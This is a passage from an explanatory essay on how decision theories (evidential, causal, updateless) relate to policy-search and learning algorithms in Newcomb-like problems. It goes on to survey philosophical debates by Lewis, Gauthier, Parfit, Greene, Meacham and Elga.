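In the smoking lesion problem, the search varies the policy at random, which breaks the correlation between smoking and the lesion, as randomisation does in a medical trial. The search therefore learns to smoke. The predictor term is zero because the policy doesn't affect the lesion. In the Newcomb problem, random variation preserves the correlation between the policy and the prediction, because the predictor reads whichever policy the search is testing.

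The result would be different if the learner only studied existing behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an evidential agent can estimate its expected utilities by watching similar agents face the same decision and recording what they observe, do and receive. An agent that learned from records of the general population would refrain, because the lesion influenced the choices in those records. Aryal and colleagues raise a similar concern that evidential agents take the best action in Newcomb's problem but misunderstand why it is best, and so may choose wrongly in problems that look similar.

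Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent can't consistently both one-box and smoke, but maximising J leads to both. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a thought experiment that shows how the two problems differ. A causal agent would accept an offer, made before the prediction, to bind itself to one-boxing, because that makes a full box more likely. It would reject an offer, made before any cancer spreads, to bind itself to not smoking, because that does nothing for its health.

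Evidential decision theorists can reply with the *tickle defence*, associated with Ellery Eells. The lesion presumably affects the choice by producing a craving, or "tickle", that the agent can notice. If the lesion influences the choice only through the craving, then among people with the craving, smokers and non-smokers have the lesion equally often. An agent that knows about its craving therefore learns nothing more about whether it has the lesion by deciding to smoke, so it smokes for the extra 1,000.

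The defence is a problem for anyone who wants evidential theory to recommend one-boxing, because the same argument led Jeffrey and Eells to expect evidential agents to two-box. Eells held that evidential and causal theory always recommend the same act. Oesterheld (2019) disagrees in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, citing arguments by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price.

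The verdicts so far, for accurate predictors, are:

| Problem | Policy with the highest J | Evidential choice after observing | Causal choice after observing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | One-box | Two-box |
| Transparent Newcomb | One-box | Two-box | Two-box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
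| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain, without the tickle defence | Smoke |

### Doing what has worked before

A learner can act as one of these theories recommends without deliberately following it. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) considers a learner that follows what psychologists call the law of effect. In each new problem, it repeats the actions that high rewards followed in similar problems. Oesterheld argues that this rule results in evidential decision theory. With enough experience, the average reward that has followed an action approaches E[r | a], the expected reward given that action, which is the action's evidential expected utility.

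The argument is missing an assumption about what varied while the learner gathered its experience. Against a policy-reading predictor in the Newcomb problem, an agent whose policy never changes will have earned 5 more on average from two-boxing than from one-boxing, so it will two-box if it does what has worked.

Suppose instead that the record pools many policies, which one-box with different probabilities p and an average probability m. The average reward from one-boxing then exceeds the average from two-boxing by

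10 × Var(p) / (m(1 − m)) − 5

The fraction Var(p)/(m(1 − m)) is the share of the variation in actions that comes from differences between policies. It is 0 if the policy never changes and 1 if every policy is pure. One-boxing has earned more on average than two-boxing when this share is above one half. In the earlier example with two prompts, where p was 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other, the share is 0.64 and one-boxing has earned 1.4 more on average.

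So the law of effect favours one-boxing against this predictor only if the learner tries different policies and compares their rewards. If the predictor foresees the sampled action itself, sampling different actions from a single policy is enough.

The same rule can fail to maximise J when the agent observes something before acting. Suppose a learner keeps a separate record for each situation, and the predictor foresees the agent's draw 99 per cent of the time. In the XOR blackmail example, the learner would record an average loss of about $2,100 when it paid after a letter and about $917,000 when it refused. It would learn to pay, although J is about $900 lower for a policy of paying than for a policy of refusing. It would also learn the evidential choice shown in the table for each of the other four predictor problems.

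Such a learner makes the causal choice in all five predictor problems if the predictor reads only the policy and the policy stays fixed while the learner gathers its record. Termites are then equally common whether the learner answers a letter by paying or by refusing, so the record shows only that paying costs $1,000. The learner therefore refuses, in agreement with J, though it does so because its record contains no correlation between paying and termites.

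The agent's behaviour also depends on what its rewards are based on. Oesterheld's 2019 paper studies an agent whose overseer rewards it according to an estimate of how much good it has done. The agent's own decision theory determines its behaviour if the overseer sees the final payoff, but the overseer's decision theory determines it if the overseer sees only the action.

For example, suppose a predictor has an accuracy of 0.9 and the payoffs are 10 and 5. An overseer who reasons evidentially from the action would award 9 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing. A causal overseer who thinks the box is full half the time would award 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing. Each overseer gives each action a fixed reward, so the predictor term is zero. An exact maximiser of J and a score-function learner would both learn to follow the overseer's decision theory.

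### An evidential agent that knows its own policy

The score-function estimator can itself be read as a kind of evidential reasoning. For each action, it uses the average reward among rounds in which the agent drew that action from its current policy:

E[r | a, π]

This is the evidential expected utility of the action for an agent that already knows π. If the predictor reads only the policy, the agent's draw tells such an agent nothing more about the box:

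P(full | a, π) = P(full | π)

The evidential and causal calculations then agree, and two-boxing comes out ahead by 5.

Knowing the policy has the same effect as noticing the craving in the tickle defence. Suppose an agent thinks its policy is equally likely to have p = 0.9 or p = 0.1. It takes one-boxing as evidence for p = 0.9, so it prefers one-boxing by the same 1.4 as in the pooled record. If it then learns that p is 0.9, that is good news about the box, but the agent now prefers two-boxing by 5 because its choice is no longer evidence about p.

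A predictor that foresees the sampled action has information that the policy doesn't contain. Even an agent that knows p = 0.8 then learns that the box is full when it draws one-boxing. The same estimator therefore agrees with causal decision theory when the predictor reads the policy, and with ordinary evidential decision theory when the predictor foresees the action.

The same distinction qualifies MIRI's statement that tickle defences don't help in XOR blackmail. The statement is true if the predictor foresees the act itself. But if the predictor responds only to the policy, an agent that knows its policy learns nothing about termites from paying, so it refuses.

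An agent also can't evaluate its alternatives evidentially if it is certain what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein note that if an agent's model of a deterministic world is accurate enough, it gives probability zero to any action the agent won't take, and conditional probabilities are undefined for such events. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring their agents to give every action some positive probability. Yudkowsky and Soares let the agent ignore actions with probability zero, so an evidential agent that is certain it will two-box does two-box. A policy-gradient learner has a similar problem with actions that its policy never takes.

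*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) suggests that a small change to policy gradient would produce updateless behaviour. Policy gradient usually credits each action only with the rewards that come after it. The change is to credit each action with all the rewards in the episode, including earlier ones, so that the learner treats the whole policy as the thing it is optimising.

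Suppose a predictor gives the agent 10 in advance if it predicts that the agent will pay 5 later. The agent doesn't see whether the money has arrived, and the request for payment comes in every episode. If q is the probability of paying, the expected return is J = 5q, so always paying is best.

| What the learner credits | Predictor reads the policy | Predictor foresees the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards only | −5 for paying | −5 for paying |
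| All rewards in the episode | −5 for paying | +5 for paying |

Counting earlier rewards helps only if they are correlated with the action drawn. When the predictor reads the policy, agents that pay and agents that refuse have received the advance equally often, so including it only adds noise. The change doesn't help in counterfactual mugging against either kind of predictor, because the $10,000 comes in episodes where the agent never acts. The suggestion is therefore too general, but ignoring earlier rewards is a real limitation of the usual method when the predictor has access to the agent's random draw.

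### The training distribution as a prior

An updateless agent's behaviour depends on its initial beliefs, or prior. In policy optimisation, the distribution of training episodes acts as the prior, because J is an average over those episodes.

In counterfactual mugging, let h be the share of training episodes in which the coin lands heads. Then

J(q) = q(10,000h − 100(1 − h))

The best policy pays if h is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If the programmer trains only on episodes in which Omega asks for money, h is zero and the best policy refuses. After training, an agent trained this way will refuse to pay even if it receives the same request as an agent that learned to pay.

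Other predictors in the training mix can also change which policy is better. One reader of Nesov's post proposed "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega. If No-mega appears in a fraction n of episodes and Omega in the rest, a policy of paying earns an average of $4,950(1 − n) and a policy of refusing earns $10,000n, so refusing is better when n is above about 0.33. An updateless agent evaluates its policy by the beliefs it held before Omega appeared, and J likewise includes the episodes with No-mega. No-mega therefore affects which policy is better even though, as some readers objected, the agent knows which predictor it is facing once Omega has appeared.

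Leaving out episodes in which the agent never acts can change which policy appears better. Demski describes a creator who builds an agent and runs it only if it would plant flowers. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for being run, and planting reduces its reward by 1. Each time the creator considers running the agent, a policy of planting earns 9 and a policy of not planting earns 0. But if the training data covered only agents that were already running, and credited each with the 10 for being run, planting would appear to earn 9 and not planting 10. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a programmer would make the same mistake by discarding the episodes that end in the desert.

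Demski's own method requires a choice about how much an agent should know when it selects its policy. It uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm whose beliefs about mathematical statements improve as it does more computation. The agent selects a policy using the beliefs from a short run, and the policy then uses a longer run to choose an action. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact that is hard to calculate. The agent will learn to pay if it selects its policy before it can work out the answer. If it waits too long, it already knows that the "coin" landed tails, but its beliefs are too poor to support sensible policies if it selects too early. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no principled way to choose the moment.

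A programmer who trains a policy on such problems faces a similar choice. Suppose Omega uses the parity of a digit of π, with odd digits counting as tails. If every training episode uses the same odd digit, heads never occurs and the best policy refuses. If the digit varies and the policy can't compute its parity, half the episodes are heads and the best policy pays, with a J of 4,950.

A policy that can calculate the digit does better still, with a J of 5,000. Omega always says the digit is odd when it asks for payment. If the policy calculates that the digit is even, the request must be part of Omega's prediction, so agreeing to pay wins $10,000 at no cost. If the digit is odd, refusing saves $100. Maximising J would therefore produce an agent that agrees to pay only in Omega's predictions and refuses every real request.

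Further training can also change the effective prior. Suppose an agent has learned to pay Omega by training on a balanced mix of heads and tails episodes, and the programmer then continues training it on records of real requests. Those requests all come after tails, so each update favours refusing. The agent loses its updateless behaviour because the new training distribution no longer includes the heads episodes, in which a willingness to pay earned $10,000.

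## Do these results show that one-boxing is rational?

In Newcomb's problem, a search for the highest J produces an agent that earns 10, while a causal agent earns 5. It is tempting to infer that one-boxing is the rational choice. That inference needs three premises:

1. A search that tests each policy against a predictor that has read it selects one-boxers.
2. One-boxers earn more than two-boxers.
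3. If one way of choosing predictably earns more than another, it is the more rational way to choose.

The first two premises follow from the payoffs when the predictor is accurate, so the dispute is about the third. The first premise also adds little to the second, since the search selects one-boxers only because they earn more. A score-function learner facing the same policy-reading predictor ends up two-boxing, so a choice can't be rational just because a learning algorithm settles on it.

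Eliezer Yudkowsky has recommended starting from the agents who leave with the most money and inferring what is reasonable from them. A search over policies automates the first step. The blog post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* objects that someone could also reward agents for honestly believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument, and the reward would not improve their reasoning.

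### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers aren't rich because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He argued that they never had a choice about whether to have the million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose, and that they took all the money there was.

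Lewis did not expect this to persuade one-boxers. Suppose the predictor announces that it will fill the box only for people it expects to choose irrationally by evidential standards. If two-boxing is the irrational choice, two-boxers will find the box full and get 15, while one-boxers get 0. But then evidential theory recommends two-boxing, so two-boxing isn't irrational. The same contradiction arises if one-boxing is the irrational choice. Evidential theorists can therefore consistently deny that anyone could predictably reward irrationality this way, while causal theorists can consistently say that Newcomb's predictor does, a result Lewis called a standoff.

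Measuring rationality by J does not settle the dispute, because anyone who uses that standard has already assumed that Lewis is wrong. J includes the reward, so no predictor can make a policy the most profitable one while leaving its J low.

The two sides also disagree about which comparison of earnings is fair. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* stages a debate between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Erica takes long-run riches as evidence of rationality if a person repeatedly faces the same choice and makes it the same way. Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. If we compare only people who face the same box contents, two-boxers always earn 5 more.

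Schwarz makes Chloe's point with the example of a dinner for decision theorists. The host offers causal theorists a five-star menu and gives evidential theorists a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but that is no evidence for their theory.

Even if earnings do count, they do not always favour evidential theory. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet.

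An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less. It can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. A search over policies would also select betting on the Yankees. The third premise therefore supports choosing the policy with the highest J, and doing so agrees with evidential theory only in some problems.

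### Installing a policy is also an act

Causal theorists have a second reply, which accepts everything the search finds. If a programmer sets the parameters before the predictor reads them, the choice of parameters causes the forecast. Causal theory then counts the forecast among the effects of that choice:

| What the causal theorist is choosing | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| A policy, before the predictor reads it | 10 | 5 |
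| An act, when the box is already full | 10 | 15 |
| An act, when the box is already empty | 0 | 5 |

All three rows are causal calculations. A programmer who accepts causal decision theory should install a one-boxing policy, and should regard the score-function estimator as faulty here because it omits one of the effects of changing θ. Both theories recommend the policy that the search selects, so the search result doesn't favour either theory.

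According to Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, James Joyce holds that it is rational for people to become one-boxers if they know that a Newcomb problem is coming. He also holds that once the prediction is fixed, two-boxing is better for them whatever kind of person they are. Joyce sees no inconsistency between these claims.

The position does mean that causal theory can recommend creating an agent that will reject the theory's advice. Brian Skyrms asked when a decision rule would recommend itself as the rule to adopt. Meacham regards a rule's failure to recommend itself as some reason to look for another, and points out that evidential theory fails too, since it would recommend a different rule to anyone about to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, denies that such a failure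 counts against a theory, because a theory of rationality is meant to be true, and it may be true even if believing it makes people worse off.

### Greene's two experiments

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares decision theory to testing a medicine. An experimenter varies one thing, the independent variable, and measures its effect on something else. In Newcomb's problem, the experimenter could vary either the act or the decision theory the agent uses.

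An experiment that varies the agent's act starts when the agent can act. The forecast is already fixed by then, so two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. An experiment that varies the agent's decision theory starts when the agent can adopt a theory, which Greene takes to be before the forecast in the standard problem. Agents with a one-boxing theory then earn 10, and those with a two-boxing theory earn 5. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks the two sides disagree about what to vary and need not disagree about causation.

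The learning algorithms come close to running these experiments, and each accurately measures the effect of what it varies. When the predictor reads the policy, a score-function learner keeps the policy fixed while sampling different actions, and credits two-boxing with 5. An evolution strategy varies the parameters before the predictor reads them, and finds that one-boxing policies earn up to 5 more.

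However, the match depends on the predictor. If the predictor knows the agent's random seed, sampling actions favours one-boxing by 5, because the seed is a common cause of the sampled action and the forecast. Taking one box still causes a loss of 5 once the contents are fixed. This case fits another kind of experiment Greene describes, which leaves the forecast uncontrolled and measures how acts correlate with returns. It suits evidential theorists, who don't require the link between acts and returns to be causal. Perturbing parameters can favour two-boxing if the predictor reads an old checkpoint. We therefore need to know both what an algorithm varies and how the forecast was made to tell which of Greene's experiments the algorithm is running.

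Greene's framework also handles Schwarz's dinner case by excluding any problem whose rewards depend essentially on which decision theory an agent uses. A demon that kills causal decision theorists is no evidence against causal decision theory, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective. The framework allows Newcomb's problem because the predictor responds to predicted one-boxing, whatever reasoning leads to it. It also allows a predictor that samples a program's choices, because such a predictor treats programs with the same action probabilities alike.

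Greene still has to justify varying theories instead of acts. Greene argues that if people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the most rational should tend to do best, and that it would be odd for rationality to hold someone back. A two-boxer can reply that the luck was not the same, because one group found full boxes and the other empty ones. Greene treats the full box as an effect of the agent's theory, while the two-boxer treats it as part of the situation in which the agent has to choose.

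### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

David Gauthier proposed a principle that would let us infer that an act is rational from the fact that it follows the best policy. He held that a disposition is rational if a person can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other, and that an act is rational if it results from a rational disposition. If he is right, one-boxing is rational because the one-boxing policy is the best one to have.

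In Parfit's counterexample, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational. But Parfit thinks the crazy things the man does while drugged are irrational, even though it was rational to bring them about. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

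Gauthier objected that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats are pointless. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This achieves nothing, but it is still rational under Gauthier's principle.

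In another of Parfit's cases, two people share a desert island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow it up. The victim escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and the other can see this. One day the bomber forgets and demands a coconut. Ignoring the threat will kill them both. Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring it would be rational, and later revised the principle. Parfit considers three versions, which give different results in Newcomb's problem:

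| An act is rational if it results from a disposition that | The coconut | Newcomb's problem, after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Was reasonable to acquire | Refuse and die | One-box |
| The agent still has reason to think was beneficial overall | Hand it over, unless the disposition once saved the victim's life | One-box |
| Is beneficial to have now | Hand it over | Two-box |

The third version avoids the fatal result, but it no longer supports one-boxing, because a disposition to one-box brings no further benefit once the predictor has filled the box. Parfit makes the same point about promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but may not help them when they could secretly break it.

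Parfit also rejects inferring that a belief is true from the benefits of holding it. A demon might reward people for believing that rational acts require being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie, but this belief would still be false. So even if causal theory implied that people should make themselves believe that one-boxing is rational, that would not show that the belief is true.

A defender of Gauthier can answer that Newcomb's problem differs from the robbery because the act is part of what the predictor rewards. The robber responds to the man's insanity, and the burnt manuscripts are a side effect. A policy-reading predictor responds to the probability of one-boxing, so no policy can earn the full 10 without one-boxing every time. Parfit can accept this, because an act may be irrational even if the agent's dispositions make it unavoidable. On that view, an agent with the best possible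 policy will sometimes act irrationally and has no reason to wish for a different policy.

### Agents that can't bind themselves

Causal agents would often do better if they could commit themselves in advance. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that when agents lose because they can't do this, the theory they follow is not at fault. In their example, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she loses 10. Taking any single piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many, so she accepts every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost all of the apple's value without the penalty.

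The defence, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. This would excuse evidential theory in both the baseball case and transparent Newcomb, because an evidential agent would bind itself before the predictor's announcement in the first and before seeing the money in the second. It would also excuse causal theory in the ordinary Newcomb problem if the agent could bind itself before the forecast.

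Meacham rejects the principle because adding the option to bind oneself creates a different decision problem, and doing well there does not excuse doing badly in the original. Causal theorists have sometimes answered Death in Damascus by giving the man a coin that Death can't predict, and Meacham thinks this changes the problem in the same way. The excuse would be good if every theory failed without binding. But an agent following Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* does whatever it would have bound itself to do, judging by its initial beliefs, and needs no advance warning or special willpower.

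Cohesive theory resembles the updateless theory, and it too needs an account of how policies are linked to outcomes. Greene points out a difficulty with using causal links. From its initial beliefs, the agent doesn't know whether it is choosing before or after the forecast. Let b be its probability of being before it. With payoffs of 10 and 5, a one-boxing policy gains 5 in that case and loses 5 otherwise, so its expected advantage is

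5b − 5(1 − b) = 10b − 5

The agent one-boxes only if b is above one half, or above about 0.001 with the original dollar amounts. It is hard to say what b should be for an agent with no evidence about the date. Using evidential links would avoid this difficulty, but Greene objects that the theory would then recommend not smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

### A prediction made before the policy was chosen

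The advice to install a one-boxing policy works only if the agent installs it before the forecast. Meacham considers a predictor that made its forecast before the agent was born. A causal agent that can bind itself still two-boxes in this case, because nothing it does can affect what is in the box, whereas an evidential agent binds itself to one-boxing.

The same case arises in training when the predictor reads only the training program. Two-boxing is then better for every θ, but a program that produces one-boxers earns more. Greene says that an experiment that varies what produces the agent tests an "agent generator", so its results are not evidence about whether the agents are rational.

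For a causal theorist, this is the clearest case for two-boxing. The agent's act, policy and decision theory have no influence on the money in the box. The box is as fixed as the smoking lesion, and most people think it reasonable to smoke when the lesion is already either present or absent. Among agents that face the same box, two-boxers also end up richer.

A one-boxer can reply that the forecast is just as reliable as before. Even the causal theorist expects one-boxers to find the money and two-boxers to find nothing. If causal theory is right, an agent choosing its policy must find out whether the predictor looked at it shortly before or shortly after that choice, even though the timing doesn't affect how well one-boxers and two-boxers can expect to do.

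Barnett tries to support one-boxing without giving up causal decision theory. On this view, the relevant cause is having been the kind of agent that takes a certain act, and the predictor responds to that. The agent's policy has no similar connection to the lesion in the smoking lesion problem or the termites in XOR blackmail, so the theory still recommends smoking and refusing the blackmail. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, the theory would have to say that the agent was already of that kind before it existed, or trace the prediction to something that later produced the agent. A causal theorist can object that the agent controls neither.

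*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, makes both positions look absurd. Professor Causey keeps touching electrical outlets that scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts a touch, it shocks anyone who touches it and gives anyone who doesn't a worse shock. If it predicts no touch, it plays a pleasant melody to anyone who touches it and otherwise does nothing. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey touches every outlet and always gets a shock, while people who leave the outlets alone never do. The building's cats learn to keep away after one shock, but a policy-gradient learner would not learn this if the outlet read only its policy.

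Professor Evidentia wants to spare a visitor pain. A week ago, a device predicted whether she would give the visitor a shock today, and gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Evidentia prepares to give the shock because doing so would be good evidence that the visitor escaped the twenty. When the visitor tries to tell her what happened last week, she puts her fingers in her ears, because either answer would make the shock pointless.

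Elga thinks that the two professors face the same choice in different settings, so anyone who rejects Causey's decision should accept Evidentia's, and vice versa. Most people at first think both decisions are irrational. Elga suspects that at least one of the stories is misleading, and argues that defenders of either theory need to explain why the opposite reaction is so tempting.
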